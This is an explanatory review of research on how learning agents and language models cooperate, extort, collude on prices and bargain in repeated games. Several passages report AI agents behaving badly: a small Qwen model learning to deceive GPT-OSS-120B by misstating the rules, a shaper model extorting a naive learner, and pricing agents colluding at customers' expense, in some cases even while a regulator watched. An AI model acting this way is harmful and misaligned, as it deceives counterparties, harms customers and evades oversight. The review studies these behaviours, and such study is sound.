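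If both agents always claim all the coins, each gets five per round. Those five are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each agent has the winning hand equally often, so both average 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand always leaves all the coins to the other, the other gets 100, and both average 50. Naively trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still both claimed all the coins.

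Piche and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and these agents learned to cooperate. When they matched these cooperators with the naively trained defectors, the average rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma (the row agent's reward comes first).

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Defector | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

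In Baumann's terms, this table has a greed of 0.7 and a fear of 10. An agent therefore gains little by defecting against a cooperator, yet naive training still ended in mutual defection. Training on the sum of rewards isn't a safe remedy, because a defector can easily exploit the resulting agents. A principal would want an agent that cooperates with cooperators and protects itself from everyone else.

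To train such agents, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. LOLA would have been impractical, because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, and language models have billions. Advantage Alignment changes only the score that ordinary training gives to each move. The basic ingredient is the advantage, which measures how much better a move turned out than the agent's average result from the same position. If A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two agents' advantages in round t, agent 1's move in that round gets the score

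A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

Training makes the move more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. A₂(t) is positive if the round went well for the other agent. The bracket adds up how well earlier rounds went for agent 1, and the discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. β scales everything added to A₁(t), so setting it to zero leaves A₁(t) alone, which is naive learning.

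Suppose that in the cap game, handing over her cap has an advantage of −1 for Rose and +2 for Bill, and let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. If Bill has treated her well and the bracket is +1, the score is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so Rose learns to hand over her cap. If he has treated her badly and the bracket is −1, the score is −2.8, so she learns to keep it. The formula encourages reciprocity by rewarding her for helping Bill after good rounds and for hurting him after bad ones.

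The formula reflects Rose's self-interest, not concern for Bill. Duque and colleagues derived it by assuming that the other agent more often chooses moves from which it expects a higher payoff. If Rose can raise Bill's payoff from cooperating, he will cooperate more often. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by summing the extra term over all the other agents.

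Qwen models trained with the alignment term averaged 2.96 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 3, compared with 1.0 without the term. In Split No-Comm, agents trained with the term averaged 109.8 when playing each other, about 86% of what full cooperation would have produced, while defectors got 82.5. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6, compared with 27.5 for defectors.

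These agents were hard to exploit. Against defectors in Trust-and-Split, they got 26.2 to the defectors' 30.0, a much smaller gap than unconditional cooperators suffered. But they took more than their share when they played against unconditional cooperators, getting 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two games about division.

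In another experiment, Piche and colleagues used naive learning to train a small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed agent. The fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for instance, it would insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in a published example it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether it was being deceived. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, was also deceived this way in a single run. When the learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent instead, it found no way to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate.

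The method is still unreliable. In each of the two division games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. On a second model family, with the settings used for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model produced malformed text. Success in Split No-Comm also depended on having agents practise against older versions of themselves, since without those opponents they became greedy. And during training each agent needs to know how well the other is doing, which rival firms would be reluctant to reveal. (The finished agents don't need this information.)

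### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can influence how another agent learns can use that influence to exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of small language models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two naive learners ended up with 1.00 each per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A "shaper" using the paper's method, ShapeLLM, then replaced one of them. The naive learner updated its policy every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five of those updates, so it could learn how its behavior affected the other's training. The shaper ended up with 3.96 per round and its opponent with 0.10.

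This is worse than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, which still leaves the victim better off than mutual defection. ShapeLLM's victim could have got a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. The naive learner did not learn to do this because the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep it cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate instead. They tested only one model, with two billion parameters, and allowed it to choose moves but not to send messages.

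Weis and colleagues found that when both sides can extort, the pressure can push both towards cooperation. They trained small neural networks on 100-round games with the cap game's payoffs, each reduced by 1. The networks played half their games against other learning networks and half against simple players with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, chosen at random: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks weren't given the opponent's type and had to infer it from the opponent's moves. With both training algorithms the researchers tried, the learning networks ended up cooperating with each other.

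Weis and colleagues took the process apart to find out why.

1. A network that meets many different simple players learns to identify each one during the game and switch to the best reply. It adapts within a single game, without any further training.
2. This adaptability makes it vulnerable. When the researchers froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned extortion. The frozen network kept adjusting to its opponent and so cooperated on unfair terms.
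3. Two extortionate networks that then trained against each other each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, in their lasting policies.

In the full experiment all of this happens at once, because the random opponents keep the networks adaptable. Removing those opponents led to mutual defection. Telling each network at the start whom it was facing had the same result. A network with that information doesn't need to learn to adapt during play, and an opponent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted into cooperating.

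This may explain why naive training failed for the language models of Piche and colleagues, which practised only against themselves, much like the networks without random opponents. Older versions of themselves did not provide enough variety, since agents trained against them without the alignment term also became greedy. Weis and colleagues argue that ordinary training against varied opponents could lead language models to cooperate, because such models already adapt to what they read in a conversation. But their own networks were tiny, and with one of the two algorithms, pairs of extortionate networks moved towards cooperation and then, in some runs, fell back into defection.

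### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In the studies so far, researchers had to arrange the training carefully to get cooperation. In markets, people worry that learning agents will cooperate when nobody wants them to. For example, two shops might buy rice at $1.00 a kilogram and sell it to customers who would pay up to $2.00. Each shop charges either $1.80 or $1.50. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows each shop's profit in cents per kilogram sold in the whole market.

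| | Other shop charges $1.80 | Other shop charges $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $1.80 | 40, 40 | 0, 50 |
| Shop charges $1.50 | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. With grim trigger, shops that meet repeatedly can sustain the high price if δ is at least 0.4. Together they then earn 30 cents more on every kilogram, all of it paid by the customer. The high price is the cooperative point for the shops because the product in the Nash bargaining solution includes only the players' gains, and the customers are not players.

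In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers whose products differed slightly. The programs did not communicate, knew nothing about the market at the start, and were not told to collude. They consistently learned to charge prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Prices also stayed high with three or four sellers, though they fell as the number of sellers rose.

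These programs were naive learners too, but they didn't drift to the equivalent of mutual defection. They had much of what had helped the Q-learners of Sandholm and Crites: lookup tables, a memory of past prices and a very long period of exploration. A seller that has tried price cuts many times against a rival that responds to them can learn that a cut brings a profit now and a price war later.

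Critics doubt that high prices always arise this way. Some learners may charge too much because they haven't learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which short-sighted programs with no memory restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones. Programs without memory can't punish anyone, so their high prices look like a failure to learn. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin that raises a similar doubt about other results. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes a proof that prices can rise when one seller uses a standard learning rule and the other roughly optimises against it.

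Calvano and colleagues reply that economists should look at the programs' strategies as well as their prices. By that test their own programs were colluding, because the programs punished price cuts. Customers pay the same whether or not sellers are colluding, but the difference affects how long high prices will last. A seller that has merely failed to find a better price may find it later or switch to better software.

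The result also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven standard algorithms with each other in a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. One of the algorithms, PPO, maximises its total reward over time and still moved to competitive prices in most of its pairings, so taking future profit into account isn't enough to keep prices high. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played a copy of itself. UCB learns only from its own profits, without using the rival's price, so its high prices probably don't depend on the kind of punishment that Calvano and colleagues found.

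Slow learning used to be another reason for doubt. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than eleven years to complete 100,000 periods, though the programs began to raise prices much earlier.

### Language models as sellers and bidders

Language models avoid most of this delay because they don't have to discover pricing by trial and error. In one of Bichler and colleagues' experiments, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after each sale and lowered it when it failed to sell. From the third period on, the model matched the program's price. The two then split the customers, which the program counted as a sale, so it kept raising its price. By period 21 both were charging the maximum.

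*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached high prices and profits without being told to collude. Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into the models' reasoning, prices rose significantly, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation was part of the cause, as it is in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

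Whether two language models keep prices high depends on how their owners set them up. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in a market for identical goods. In the first, each model received the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Pairs of these agents kept prices high. In the second, each model received a summary of its own past results and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods. These pairs moved towards the competitive price.

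The researchers then varied the parts of the set-up one at a time, in a market with differing goods. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects, though individual runs varied widely. This fits the theory of repeated games, since an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the models' written notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when histories were summarised and prices hidden. The notes match what the agents did here, though they may not reflect how a model chose its price.

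Sellers have a reason to adopt these systems even if prices stay low. The agents that worked from summaries took 71–72% of total profits against four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. Faster opponents did better. One algorithm, which used its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, priced just below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profits until the model cut its price.

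Differences between sellers usually make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical, patient language models kept prices high, while mixed pairs were less successful. Model size was an exception, because a larger model could set a high price and a smaller one would follow it. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight could reduce collusion, but agents under urgent pressure could keep colluding even while a regulator watched.

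Buyers can cooperate at a seller's expense in the same way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource, with each agent's share proportional to its bid. In the version with two bidders who each value the whole resource at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9, and the seller's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

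Agents told to consider only the current round went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents with a longer horizon lowered their bids together and approached the best joint result, but Yao and colleagues had explained the benefit of doing so in the prompt and told the agents to punish a bidder who took advantage. The study therefore showed that the agents could carry out such a scheme, but not that they would think of it themselves. Agents in groups where each saw only the total of the bids did not reach the best joint result.

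There is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, as one would expect if the programs were responding to each other. Most of the experiments also involve only two sellers, and theory and laboratory studies with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

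Competition law is hard to apply to this behavior because it mainly targets explicit agreements, and these agents can keep prices high without making one. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could also miss the cause of high prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, similar language models produced high or competitive prices depending largely on what information they received about the market.

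## Do language models cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Recent language models almost always defect when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. When the game lasts several rounds, many models cooperate, though some hardly ever do. In these experiments, researchers describe the rules in a prompt and ask for a move. They test the models as released, without the further training that pushed small models towards defection.

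*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which two early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, cooperated more than humans typically do and often let defections go unpunished. GPT-4 was much less forgiving in another experiment, where it defected for the rest of the game after its partner had defected once, as the grim trigger strategy does.

### Twenty-five models compared

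*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The prompts labeled the two moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, instead of "cooperate" and "defect". They also included the full history of play and the number of rounds, which was ten.

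Sixteen mostly smaller models played against themselves, each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times per pairing. The nine larger models cost more to run, so they played only the fixed strategies, once each. The table gives results for seven of the 25 models. All the figures combine results from the cooperation games, so none of them measures play in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

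| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
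| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano are at opposite extremes of cooperation among the models tested. Most of the cooperative models reciprocate, and Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat. The strangest result is that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2% of the time) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%). The models behaved much more alike in auctions and coordination games, which suggests that the differences in cooperation are not just differences in competence.

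The ranking partly reflects who played whom. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that it could respond to, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer, did so in only 50%. Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of all rounds and 37% of rounds after the first. If it had faced Opus's mix of opponents and responded to their moves at the same rates, the second figure would have been about 51%. Opus caused some of the difference in opponents itself, since tit-for-tat cooperates more with a partner that cooperates. No mix of opponents would have raised GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate much, because it defected against almost everyone.

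Cooperation also fell with each new generation of OpenAI's Mini models and rose with each new generation of Google's Flash models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5% and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. But neither trend holds across all of each company's models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that models from different Chinese labs also differ. A firm that upgrades its agent to a newer model can't assume that the agent will cooperate as often as before.

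A model's cooperation rate does not predict how much it demands in bargaining. When models bargained with each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of the total, whether or not they were cooperative in the other games. A principal therefore can't find a tough negotiator by looking for a model that defects. This result makes sense if making a deal and keeping one are separate problems. Demands may still depend on the developer, since Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models asked for 32–41% in the Nash demand game and that OpenAI's newest models asked for more.

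### The last round

Backward induction predicts defection in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. People follow this prediction only partly, and 10–20% still cooperate in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of its games in round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of its games in round nine and 57% in round ten.

Gemini 3 Pro's play is the best reply to tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30. Affonso compares Gemini's play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player cooperates only while a reputation is still useful.

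Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a value in itself for the Claude models, and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But a model that kept copying its partner, without considering that the game was about to end, would produce the same numbers, and Affonso concedes that the experiment can't rule this out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did react to the ending, and its cooperation fell from 61% to 32%.

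Cooperating in the last round isn't always a weakness, because two players who both cooperate score more than two who both defect. Two copies of Opus 4.6 that cooperated throughout would get 30 points each, while two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that both defected only in round ten would get 28 each. These scores are calculated, because Affonso did not pair the larger models with each other. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports differences between models. In its 20-round games with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, behavior ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection in the last round.

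### One meeting or many

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models each play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in ten separate runs. Eight defected essentially every time, as the models in *CoopEval* had. The oldest model, GPT-4o, seemed to choose almost at random. In one-shot experiments with people, about 37% cooperate on average.

Two of those eight models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also in Affonso's study, where they cooperated 57% and 40% of the time. The obvious explanation is that a selfish player has a reason to cooperate in a repeated game but not in a single one. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested cases between these two by varying how likely a match was to continue.

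The study included seven tournaments, most of them with ten classic strategies and two language models. The first six began with two copies of every player and the seventh with four. After each of five phases, the strategies that had scored well got more copies. The models received a prompt with the payoffs, the history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise their total score. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

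| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated when, in theory, selfish players can do so, and stopped when they can't. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from it. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Each tournament ran only once, so the final populations could easily have been different, but the gap between Gemini's 2% cooperation rate and GPT-4o mini's 96% is too large to put down to luck.

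In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating again after 63% of the rounds in which its partner had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. Claude and Gemini gained copies, while GPT-4o mini lost one. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report that language models did as well as the best of 240 classic strategies. Their study is hard to rely on because it doesn't name the models and contradicts itself about whether they adapt faster than people.

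Unlike people, some small models don't seem to cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner and play with changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as one would expect if they cared about retaliation. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and a Phi model cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

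Recent models can also cooperate in a single round if they have a selfish reason to. Kundu and colleagues told each model how similar its partner was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

Many of the models treated the similarity score, s, as the probability that the partner would make the same move, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In the cap game, a player who reasons this way expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if s is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because Rose's choice doesn't cause Bill's. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the joint total.

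### What the models' reasoning reveals

Payne and Alloui-Cros had the models write a short explanation before each of their nearly 32,000 moves, and two other language models classified a tenth of the explanations. Gemini referred to the likely length of the match in about 95% of its explanations, and GPT-4o mini in 76%. In the tournament where each round had a 25% chance of being the match's last, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time when it mentioned the length and 81.6% when it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning helps to determine the move. The pattern is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since whatever inclined the model to defect may also have shaped the explanation. GPT-4o mini could also mention a 75% chance of the game ending and then cooperate anyway, to "foster trust".

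*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies and had to infer which one it was facing. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would do. They used the probabilities the model gave to each option to track its belief about the opponent and its intended move.

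The model's beliefs tended to change before its intended move did. For instance, when the other player always cooperated, the model worked this out and soon afterwards settled on exploiting it. Deleting single sentences from the written reasoning changed the model's later predictions, so the model was using that text. But the written reasoning was incomplete, because a method for decoding the model's internal activity found words related to exploitation and punishment in many rounds where those words never appeared in the text.

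The model did worst against tit-for-tat. It gave cooperation, the best move, a probability of 71% before reasoning and only 35% by the end. It misidentified tit-for-tat as a player that always defects, because once the model had defected a few times and tit-for-tat had copied it, the recent history looked like that of such a player. In 95% of the rounds where the model's final answer was wrong, it had held the right one earlier.

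The mistake lowered the model's expected score. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so permanent mutual defection was worth about 3.3 points from any given round. The model could have expected 7 points by cooperating once for zero points and then returning to mutual cooperation. But as a game went on, it became steadily more likely to defect, and its responses expressed less doubt, whether or not they were right.

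### Does better reasoning lead to defection?

Results like this have prompted the claim that models become less cooperative as they get better at reasoning. The best-known evidence is in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one group, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. But if everyone contributed everything, each would get 32 tokens instead of 20. Players could also choose a group whose members could reward and punish each other.

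Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for ordinary models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for reasoning models. One of the reasoning models, o1-mini, wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

The same study contains evidence against the claim. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, has three settings for how much it reasons. Its contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the setting increased, though the highest setting had only one run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from three developers. Since models from different developers behaved so differently in Affonso's results, the gap between reasoning and ordinary models may have little to do with reasoning.

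A fairer test compares the same model with and without its reasoning mode. Affonso did this for two models and found little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without the mode and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its ordinary model, V3. The effect can be large in other games. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning cut Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation in a trust game by 93 percentage points, but that in the Prisoner's Dilemma capable models often cooperated 100% of the time with or without it.

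So the general claim is too strong. The evidence fits better with the idea that reasoning moves a model towards the choice it judges to be in its interest. That means defecting in a single game or a last round, but not necessarily in a long game. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 10% chance of ending after each round, the more advanced Gemini model cooperated 85% of the time, compared with 63% for its predecessor. If a model is wrong about its partner, as the small DeepSeek model was about tit-for-tat, more reasoning can take it further from its own interest.

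### Memorised games, prompts and stakes

The Prisoner's Dilemma is so famous that a model may be recalling what people have written about it instead of analysing the payoffs. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested this by swapping the payoffs so that the move called "defect" now helped both players. A model that had been cooperating should then switch to "defect". Ong ran each version 20 times on GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, and recorded the first move. The table shows how often the models chose "defect" (Y in the neutral version) after the swap.

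| Wording of the prompt | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name, keeps the prisoners and the usual names of the moves | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Neutral: moves X and Y, losses in dollars | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever adapted, and in their reasoning they recommended tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. In the second version, GPT-4o did worse with reasoning because it matched the prompt to the familiar story and then recalled the payoffs incorrectly. Wording the prompt neutrally fixed most of the problem.

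Both models are old now, and newer ones seem to respond to the payoffs more accurately. De Melo and colleagues tested models in a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the dominant move. Older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did not consistently cooperate, but Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 did almost every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newer models' choices depended on the partner's strategy and reputation, so they weren't simply cooperating by default.

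Affonso sensibly hid the names of the moves, but the models still recognized the game. They referred to cooperating and defecting in their reasoning, although the prompt offered them only letters. Models can also mistake an unfamiliar task for a competitive one. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents withholding help they could have given at no loss to themselves. In their private notes, the agents treated the help as something to trade, although giving it freely was the best policy in that setting.

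Prompts also affect cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 20% of the time in Affonso's games, but it contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and often cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemmas of *The Memory Curse*. A cooperation rate therefore depends on both the model and the set-up. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so on a large scale.

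Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that a few lines of advice can substantially change how much models earn. They had groups of four models play a series of games, starting with short Prisoner's Dilemmas and ending with a ten-round public goods game. After each game, another model wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the next prompt. Groups with these lessons averaged 153.6 tokens in the last game, compared with 211.7 for groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same series with bland advice instead of the lessons averaged 251.1. The models had learned from the lessons to expect betrayal, which was reasonable in the short games but not in the long one.

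Madmoun and Lahlou also let players send one word before moving. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is best if everyone else does it, this raised cooperation in mixed groups from 0% to 96.7%. In the public goods game it raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens because others exploited and punished the players who had announced that they would cooperate. In Baumann's terms, fear is the only reason to defect in a stag hunt, while players in the public goods game also have greed as a reason.

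Another objection is that the models have nothing at stake. Whether they try to earn the points in a prompt depends partly on their instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros told each model to maximise its score, so GPT-4o mini failed at the task when it was generous in the 75% tournament. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately set no goal, so a model that contributed to the pot wasn't making a mistake. An agent that buys or sells for a firm would normally have a goal and real money to lose, and Affonso lists such conditions among those still untested.

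There appear to be no published tests of models released since mid-2026. Even de Melo and colleagues, whose paper came out in October 2026, used models from earlier generations. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6%, so results for older models are a poor guide to what the newest ones would do.

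## When language models bargain, how close do they come to the Nash bargaining solution?

Recent language models usually agree on a deal near the Nash bargaining solution when both sides know each other's reservation prices and have equal chances to make offers. They often end up further from it when one agent makes the final offer or knows more than the other. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what selfish players would do. The Nash demand game doesn't have a single prediction for them, because any split of the surplus can be an equilibrium.

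### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model that makes a single prediction. Two players take turns to propose a division of the surplus, and the other either accepts or makes the next proposal. Delay is costly, because a share received one round later is worth only δ times as much. As *Information Bargaining* (2025) sets out, the game has only one equilibrium in which no player relies on an empty threat. The players agree at once, and if player 1 proposes first, player 1 gets the share

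(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

A player who rejects a proposal becomes the proposer one round later, so a proposal only has to match what that is worth. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares that each player keeps when proposing, then

x₁ = 1 − δ₂x₂ and x₂ = 1 − δ₁x₁

and solving these two equations gives the formula. In the rice trade, with $1.00 of surplus and both discount factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526. A seller who goes first therefore asks for $1.53, and a buyer who goes first offers $1.47. If both discount factors rise to 0.99, the first proposer gets 0.503. The more patient the players are, the closer they come to an equal split.

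This is the main argument for the Nash bargaining solution that doesn't rest on axioms. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes Rubinstein's result as essentially the same solution, and the link also holds when the players bargain over things other than money. Suppose both players have the same δ. Each gains δ times as much from the other's proposal as from their own, so the two proposals have the same product of gains (0.249 in the rice trade). As δ approaches 1, the proposals approach the agreement with the largest product from opposite sides. Selfish players who hardly mind waiting therefore reach that agreement without having to share a view of what is fair.

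Unequal patience changes the split. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 1% for the buyer and 2% for the seller, the buyer gets about two thirds of the surplus. Squaring the buyer's gain in Nash's product gives the same split, but Nash's symmetry condition rules out weighting one side's gain more than the other's.

### When a better offer elsewhere changes nothing

Suppose the rice is worth $2.00 to the buyer and costs the seller $1.00. If the buyer's disagreement payoff is her gain from buying at the shop for $1.60, the Nash bargaining solution falls from $1.50 to $1.30. Alternating offers can give a different price, even if the buyer can leave for the shop whenever she likes. She would gain 40 cents by leaving but about 50 cents by staying, so her threat to leave isn't credible and the price stays at about $1.50.

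If a shop charged $1.40, leaving would save the buyer 60 cents, so the seller would have to come down to about $1.40. He still wouldn't have to go down to $1.20, the midpoint between the shop's price and his cost, because an outside option that a player can take at will guarantees that player only a minimum.

The shop would act as a disagreement point if the buyer might end up there against her will. For example, if every rejected offer carried a small risk that the talks would collapse and leave her with the shop, patient players would settle near $1.30. Knowing of a cheaper supplier may therefore get an agent a better price or make no difference, depending on how talks can fail. This issue doesn't arise in most experiments with language models, because both sides get zero if they don't agree.

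### When both sides know the limits

In an early test of Rubinstein's prediction, Google researchers Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (*LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, 2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with full information. The seller, which moved first, had an advantage, and its share of the surplus stayed roughly constant when the researchers changed its cost, as the formula predicts. When they told an agent that it was busy and wanted a quick deal, the price moved in the predicted direction. But they inferred the agents' discount factors from the prices instead of giving the agents numerical ones, so they tested the pattern and not the exact shares.

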